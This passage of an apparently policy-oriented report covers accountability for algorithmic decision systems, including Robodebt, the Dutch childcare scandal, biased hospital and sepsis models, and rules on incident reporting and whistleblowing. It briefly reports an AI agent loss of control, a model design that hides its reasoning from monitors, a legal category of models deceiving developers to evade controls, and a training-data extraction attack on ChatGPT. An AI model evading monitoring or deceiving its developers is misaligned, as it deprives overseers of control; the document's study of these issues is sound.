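The scheme also seems to have paid many people it did not owe. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people closely involved in the assessments said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Those parents would have received at least €600 million between them. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and real victims waited longer as a result. The ministry will not reclaim the money.

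The account of seven insiders is weaker evidence than an audit, but a court judgment supports part of it. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, a digest of another NRC report, describes a family that received more than €690,000. Officials had assumed that the tax authority stopped the mother's benefits without warning. The authority's register of outgoing letters showed that it had repeatedly asked her for proof, and the court found the recovery of the benefits lawful. Government auditors examined the register only in 2025 and found it accurate and complete. Officials could have used it to settle such cases if it had been checked earlier. The family's lawyer disputes the judgment and expects to appeal.

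Other families may have received too little. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of a recognised victim. A week later three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The partisan site De Dagelijkse Standaard gives the details in *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The mother had received €197,092, and her three children €6,000 to €8,000 each. From 2017 to 2022 the state seized part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month out of a gross salary of about €3,718. She said she had lost two homes because of the debts, and the state did not dispute this. The court considered the family exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own cases.

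### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and moved online in 2016. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. The scheme spread each total evenly over the year, compared the result with the earnings the person had declared, and demanded repayment of any apparent overpayment. An article on Austaxpolicy explains that averaging assumes stable earnings, which many people without standard full-time jobs do not have. Students fare especially badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

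Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year. In the second half she studies, earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. Under invented but typical rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, so she is entitled to the full benefit and owes nothing. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, which would cut the benefit to A$100. She would then face a demand for A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total.

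Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed to it. Robodebt made it routine for people who did not supply their own records, and applied it to earnings from as far back as 2010. In the pilot, about 60% of people did not respond to the department.

The government had plenty of warning. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services received legal advice that the method did not comply with legislation, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. That year the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff had calculated by hand.

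A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later reconstructed what happened to these warnings. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* lists its findings. Officials removed any mention of averaging from the proposal that went to cabinet. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the Department of Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it and falsely explained that the scheme had changed in response. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

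Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which made a fresh decision on the evidence. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department accepted the result for that person but kept using the method on everyone else. Hearings at this first level were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a judge's speech from the Federal Court of Australia.

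The department never appealed, though an appeal would have made the argument public and could have led to a ruling with wider force. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* reports that the responsible minister later told parliament the tribunal had ruled against averaging in 424 cases. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports from the Royal Commission's findings that the lack of appeals spared the Department of Social Services the bad publicity these rulings would have caused.

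The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read Carney's ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) quotes her defence that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. But the department had a document summarising the tribunal's Robodebt cases, which she sent to its chief lawyer in April and May 2017, and nobody with authority acted on the rulings.

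The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, while facing a test case in the Federal Court, and ended the scheme in June 2020. Most of the people affected were reviewed in the intervening years. In its response to the commission, the Australian Government cites 681,292 reviews under the version that began in early 2017. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Several people took their own lives while the department was pursuing them.

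The government settled a class action in November 2020, and a court approved the settlement in June 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents showing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The claimants appealed against their own settlement in September 2024 to add claims against those officials, according to their lawyers' timeline, reproduced on the blog North Coast Voices. A year later the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

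### How much of the harm came from learning

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the system | Selected parents for checks | Calculated debts |
| Method | Scores based on past cases | Fixed averaging rule |
| What the person had to prove | Entitlement to the benefit | Actual earnings in each fortnight |
| Financial pressure | Recover enough to pay for fraud detection | Deliver promised budget savings |
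| What one person's file could reveal | An error in that file | The fault in the method |

Robodebt did this kind of damage with simple arithmetic. In both countries, people had to prove their innocence, officials needed to recover money, and those in charge ignored warnings for years. These institutional causes probably explain most of the severity and duration of the harm in the Dutch case too. Two cases are too few to put a percentage on this, and both are well known because they went so badly.

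Whether the system was learned from data made more difference to detection. Carney could see from one person's debt that averaging was unsound, and his reasoning applied to every debt calculated that way. But a Dutch judge who found that one parent had filled in her forms correctly would have learned nothing from that about how the model scored foreigners.

### Rights to notice and explanation in Europe

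Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. If the exception is a contract or consent, people can demand human review and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

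The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an organisation can have an employee approve each score. The EU Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, draws strongly on it. By similar reasoning, a Dutch parent could argue that her payments were suspended by an automated decision, because the suspension followed from the score before any official had judged her case.

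In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

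This kind of explanation could sometimes expose a pattern from a single case. If the Dutch tax authority had been required to tell a mother that her score would have been lower with a Dutch passport, one letter could have revealed that the model used nationality. Such an explanation would work less well if the model penalised her postcode, and she would first have needed to know that a model existed.

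Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if that output is not the sole basis. High-risk systems include those used to grant or reclaim public benefits. A person who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR, the Act excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, so Article 86 would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt.

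Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For uses such as benefits, the postponement would last until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would also postpone the deployer's duty to tell people that it uses such a system. It would not postpone Article 86 itself, but the right to an explanation is hard to use when the rules defining the systems it covers do not yet apply.

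### Public registers of algorithms

Governments can also publish lists of the systems they use. Amnesty recommended a public register for the Netherlands, and the Dutch government opened one in December 2022. But in October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across 70 government organisations and found only 5% of them in the register. Britain made a similar register mandatory for central government departments in early 2024, but it held just 33 records in January 2025, according to a parliamentary committee.

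Even a complete register would show a claimant only that her benefits office uses a fraud score, not whether the score affected her payment. A sentence in each refusal letter stating whether it did would be more useful to her. A register is more useful to lawyers, journalists and researchers, who can use it to find out which systems to ask about.

### From one appeal to all similar cases

The Royal Commission concluded that the right to appeal individual cases did nothing to curb a failure on Robodebt's scale. Invented figures for the benefits office show how this can happen.

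| | District with inflated scores | Other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims stopped | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeals | 100 | 400 |
| Decisions reversed | 60 | 80 |
| Reversal rate | 60% | 20% |

The office loses 28% of appeals across all districts, and the breakdown by district suggests a cause other than the late paperwork that managers might blame. If the 60% rate for appeals in the first district also held for the 900 people there who did not appeal, 540 wrongful refusals would still stand after all appeals were decided.

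That estimate may be far off, because people who appeal differ from those who do not. If residents of one district appeal only when they have strong evidence, their reversal rate will be high even under a fair score. Publishing reversal rates by group can therefore help the office decide where to look, and it should then re-examine a random sample of uncontested refusals. Calculating these rates also requires recording traits such as nationality or ethnicity, which creates a risk that someone will use them for scoring.

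An agency can also make its reversal rate look better by settling the cases it expects to lose. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recommends that agencies report settlements and withdrawals to their senior executives every quarter, along with the rate at which the tribunal overturns their decisions. The report examined four Australian agencies that account for most of the tribunal's cases. None had publicly committed to learning from the outcomes, and some treated the cases as a matter for their legal teams.

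Once an agency accepts that its method was wrong, it can reopen every similar case without waiting for people to come forward. This was fairly easy for Robodebt, because the victims were everyone whose debt rested on averaging. From July 2020 the government refunded these debts without making each person prove their case again. The Dutch had no such simple test, since parents had suffered from different decisions by different officials. They invited applications and had to sort through 69,000 of them. They rejected about 26,000 and perhaps accepted many more in error.

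How easily a deployer can reopen decisions made with a learned system depends on what it has stored. If the benefits office has kept the inputs, score and model version for each decision, it can rescore all the stopped claims with a corrected model, pay the people whose claims that model would not have stopped, and send the rest to a caseworker. If it has kept only the refusal letters, it will need something like the Dutch procedure.

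Reopening a case still comes too late for someone who has already lost a home. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommends that the welfare agency stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. The state would lose some money to people who appeal only to gain time, but it can usually recover a valid debt later. The report also recommends publishing first-level tribunal decisions that raise significant points of law, and creating a body to audit automated decisions.

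The government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle, but agencies can still disregard a tribunal ruling. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating debts affected by another method of assigning income to fortnights. Two months later the department announced that it would follow its own reading of the law. When the Federal Court approved the first Robodebt settlement, it had observed that the government could have avoided the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing them. Parliament could require agencies to follow or appeal a decision within, say, eight weeks, and suspend debt collection under the disputed method until a court has decided.

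## Discovery by researchers, journalists and insiders

An ombudsman, journalists and a tribunal member, none of whom worked for the agencies responsible, exposed much of what went wrong in the Dutch and Australian welfare cases. Outsiders also revealed most of the 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined in the AI Incident Database. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them, and journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 456.

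Even a company with extensive logs can learn of a harm from its victim. According to the California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company says it realised it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

### What the 480 incidents can show

Mumtaz and colleagues started with 1,365 records and removed older incidents, scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases largely unrelated to monitoring a system in use. They used software to search the remaining reports for keywords and combined the results with the database's own labels. They found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of the incidents, typically after the harm had occurred and in response to outside pressure.

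The count of 24 against 456 covers only incidents that became public. A fault that a company finds in its own system and quietly fixes seldom appears in a database built mostly from news articles. If companies had found and fixed another 4,000 faults this way, the database would look the same, but internal monitoring would have found 90% of the total. Automated monitors raised most of the incidents in Microsoft's internal logs, although many were outages that no newspaper would report.

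The 57.5% figure is also uncertain. An article may contain the word "suspended" because a company withdrew its system or because a campaigner demanded that it do so. The error rate of the automated coding is unknown, and Mumtaz and colleagues recommend that future work compare the coding with expert judgement.

Their most striking result concerns Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. They classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant, compared with 5.3% of the others, and they call internal monitoring "a strong indicator of better compliance". But the software scored compliance partly on how the incident was detected, so an incident caught by the company's own monitors already counted as evidence of monitoring. Much of the gap follows from that definition. The significance test shows that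 chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it can't rule out the scoring method, which is a likelier one.

The researchers acknowledge that 24 cases is a small sample and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. Their figures also do not measure breaches of the EU's AI Act, since many of the incidents happened before it was adopted in June 2024. The study does support the more modest conclusion that when an AI harm becomes public, someone outside the organisation has usually revealed it.

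### An audit of a hospital algorithm

Many US hospitals give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms.

The researchers worked with a large teaching hospital that used the algorithm. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. For each patient, the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its score, and the patient's later diagnoses, test results and costs. They also knew what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict. Outside researchers usually have only the outputs, so they can show that groups receive different scores but have to guess why.

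The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function at the same score.

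The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The study attributes this to obstacles such as transport and work, to distrust of the health system, and to how doctors treat Black patients. Because the algorithm correctly predicted this lower spending, it ranked Black patients as less in need of help than equally sick White patients.

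The developer could not have found this by checking its cost predictions more carefully, because the predictions were accurate. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o missed the harm for a similar reason, since it measured how much people liked the answers, which did not reveal the harm.

To estimate the size of the bias, the researchers replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, data that would not be available to a real algorithm in advance. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted.

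| What the new model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The model got better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so the right prediction target depends on the programme's purpose. A hospital that mainly wants to save money has some reason to predict costs, though Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises and do not reduce costs overall.

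Doctors corrected little of the bias. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Within each band of scores, picking patients at random would have made the share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 26.9%. Having a person approve each decision is therefore weak protection if that person starts from a biased list.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

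That figure comes from a test on stored data. The researchers planned to work unpaid with the manufacturer to add the improvement to a later version, but their article does not report whether more Black patients then received help. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports Obermeyer's hope that developers would run such basic checks before a product "touches a real patient".

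Soon after the study was published, New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, telling it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring health providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination by such tools. But the patients in the study had received their scores between 2013 and 2015, so at least four years passed before anyone publicly reported the fault.

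### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Nurses gave the first warning at the University of Michigan's hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the university paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. Those complaints alone could not show that the model was poor, since Covid patients were very ill and even accurate alerts are a burden when a ward is overwhelmed.

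In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), university researchers tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays from before the pandemic. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

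Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and 843 of these, about one in eight, were sepsis cases. Only 183 of those cases involved a patient who had not received antibiotics in time, so most of the correct alerts were for sepsis that doctors were already treating.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by using signs that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores generated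 after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients. For a tool meant to warn doctors early, the Michigan definition seems clearly better.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses a different kind of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems.

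| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better everywhere, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis starting within the next 12 hours. Some of the measured accuracy may also be an artefact, because the hospitals were already acting on the new alerts, which could have led doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. The study found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the change, which makes a large distortion less likely. It did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

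Outside testing appears to have contributed to a better second version, though Epic may have had other reasons to replace the first. The testing did far less to end use of the first version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues.

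### Obtaining the evidence

Both hospital studies were possible because a customer had both the scores and the patients' outcomes and let researchers compare them. Neither team needed the developer's permission. A hospital or benefits office that buys a model can keep such studies possible by refusing any contract that forbids it to publish test results.

Journalists can sometimes get similar data from public bodies. In 2016 ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS estimates a person's risk of reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, it had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of White defendants. The vendor replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. Both statements can be true when the groups' recorded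 reoffending rates differ, so the data showed a disparity but did not settle whether the tool was fair.

Most public records laws do not cover private platforms. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some access to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lets them collect data that is already public on the service, such as public posts. Researchers who want internal data must apply to a national regulator, usually in the country where the company has its European base. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data, and are studying a systemic risk in the EU. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

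Problems with researchers' access to public data have led the European Commission to take enforcement action. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. Researchers could apply for internal data only from 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. If approval is slow, the company may have replaced the model before researchers get the data.

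Article 40 also leaves out most of the systems discussed so far. It doesn't apply to a benefits score or a hospital model, and it covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine.

Anyone can test a public chatbot through an ordinary account. In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually output passages memorised from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, to give the company time to respond. Their method cost about $200 and needed no special access. But outside testers see only the answers to their own questions, and cannot tell which safety filters were applied to the model's inputs and outputs.

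A company can also close a researcher's account. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising through volunteers' browsers. Facebook said their data collection broke its rules and threatened users' privacy. AI companies' terms often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, but testing safeguards requires such attempts.

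### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Security researchers faced this problem earlier. Many companies now publish rules under which outsiders may look for security flaws, and promise not to sue anyone who follows them. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal law against computer hacking. The department wrote that policy for security flaws, so a researcher who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm cannot be sure it covers her.

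In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a wider system for reporting flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Testers would submit standard reports with enough detail for others to reproduce a flaw. Companies would accept reports about all kinds of flaws and promise legal protection to people who follow published rules of good conduct. A shared centre would pass each report to every company it might concern, since the same attack often works on several models.

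An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so protection has to depend on what the person did, such as reporting the flaw promptly, leaving other users' data alone and giving the company time to respond before publication. A company could still sue or ban anyone who broke those conditions. Even a promise not to sue or ban researchers who meet them has limits, because the company can withdraw it and it doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems the test touches. A law protecting researchers would be more reliable. Companies would lose some control over bad publicity, but that is a weak reason to keep a safety flaw secret from the people it may harm.

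### What the law protects when insiders speak

Employees can know about a danger before there are any outputs for outsiders to test. The laws that protect them differ in whom they cover and what they let people report. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train the most computationally demanding models, while the EU's Whistleblower Directive covers most employers.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
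|---|---|---|
| Applies | Since January 2026 | National laws due by December 2021; breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| People protected | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety and data protection |
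| Protected recipients | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | The employer and public authorities; the public under certain conditions |
| Response | Large developers must offer an anonymous channel with monthly updates | Feedback, normally within three months |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. That provision would not help an engineer who discovered that a fraud score penalised one district. In Europe, she could report a suspected breach of data protection law, even if she were a contractor.

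The directive also protects people who go public, if they have already reported the breach to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 does not list journalists or independent researchers among the recipients of protected reports. Under both laws, once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered for it, the employer must prove that it had other reasons. Neither law protects an employee who is worried about a danger that breaks no rule and falls short of the legal threshold.

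### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve the monitoring of models' written reasoning. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

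Over the summer Balesni had argued inside the company for an agreement among developers not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He said he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to speak about it to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, he also shared a version with Greenblatt that contained no company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the logs.

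On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more capable but made less of its thinking visible. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. About a week later the company dismissed all three.

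OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman said that the company had not approved Signal for such use, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and disappearing messages make it harder to check what employees have passed on.

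All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), says he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem.

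The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone can break a communication rule while doing assigned safety work. Outsiders also can't infer OpenAI's motive from the order of events, because the leak investigation and the researchers' campaign concerned the same subject at the same time. OpenAI could narrow the dispute by telling the three, or an independent arbiter, which information they mishandled and which policy they broke. Until it does, outsiders have little basis for deciding whether it punished dissent or a breach of its rules.

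The dismissals can discourage other employees whichever account is right. An engineer who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may avoid auditors altogether. Korbak says that former colleagues now fear raising concerns or talking to third parties, but he is a party to the dispute, so his statement is limited evidence of how many do.

SB 53 might only partly protect the three. Balesni's conversations with a board member and an executive could count as protected reports if he was describing a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The law's list of recipients does not include Greenblatt or METR, even though OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate. Legislators could close that gap by protecting what employees tell an evaluator the company has brought in, within the scope of the evaluation.

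Companies could also write down what employees may tell outside evaluators and through which channels, as Korbak has asked them to. Anthropic did part of this in October 2026. It gave METR staff access similar to its own employees' and told employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, such as model architectures, that it considers too likely to leak. This makes the boundary clearer, but an employee worried about a new architecture that hides a model's reasoning could not freely discuss the design with the evaluators best placed to judge it.

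## Duties to report incidents and to publish information

A company that learns of a harm from its own monitors or an employee can fix the fault quietly unless a law requires it to disclose the harm. The European Union and three US states have passed such laws. The laws differ most in which events they cover, and the American definitions exclude nearly all the harms described so far.

### Who must report, and when

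The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for scoring benefit claims. They must report a "serious incident", in which a system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
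- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the large chatbots, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice sets specific deadlines in days. Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

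California's SB 53 uses a narrower term, the "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

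New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition. An earlier version of the act had tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois modelled its act substantially on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
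| AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2026, with a large gap |
| EU code of practice | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 15 days; 10 after a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | August 2025 for the duty in Article 55 |
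| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Probably January 2028 |

The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties begin a year later, including incident reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Therefore, only California's of the three state reporting duties is in force in December 2026.

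When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm, or probably did, and within 15 days at most. It may send an incomplete report first. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so a company cannot postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation. The EU code also calls for an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

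All of these reports go to authorities, and neither Article 73 nor the code's reporting rules require anyone to publish them. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, though from 2027 the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary without identifying details. Illinois must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but few people will witness an event that meets the definition.

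### The postponement of Europe's high-risk rules

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the high-risk rules became law in July 2026. The rules that classify systems as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

Article 73 belongs to a different chapter of the AI Act, and the amendment did not change its start date. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 for everything not listed as an exception. The duty to report incidents with high-risk systems therefore already applies, although the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as already binding on makers of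 some regulated products. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a provider could reasonably argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

If a system was on the market before the new dates, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The invented benefits office could therefore keep using its present fraud score for more than three years before anyone had to report that it was biased.

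### Three events under the definitions

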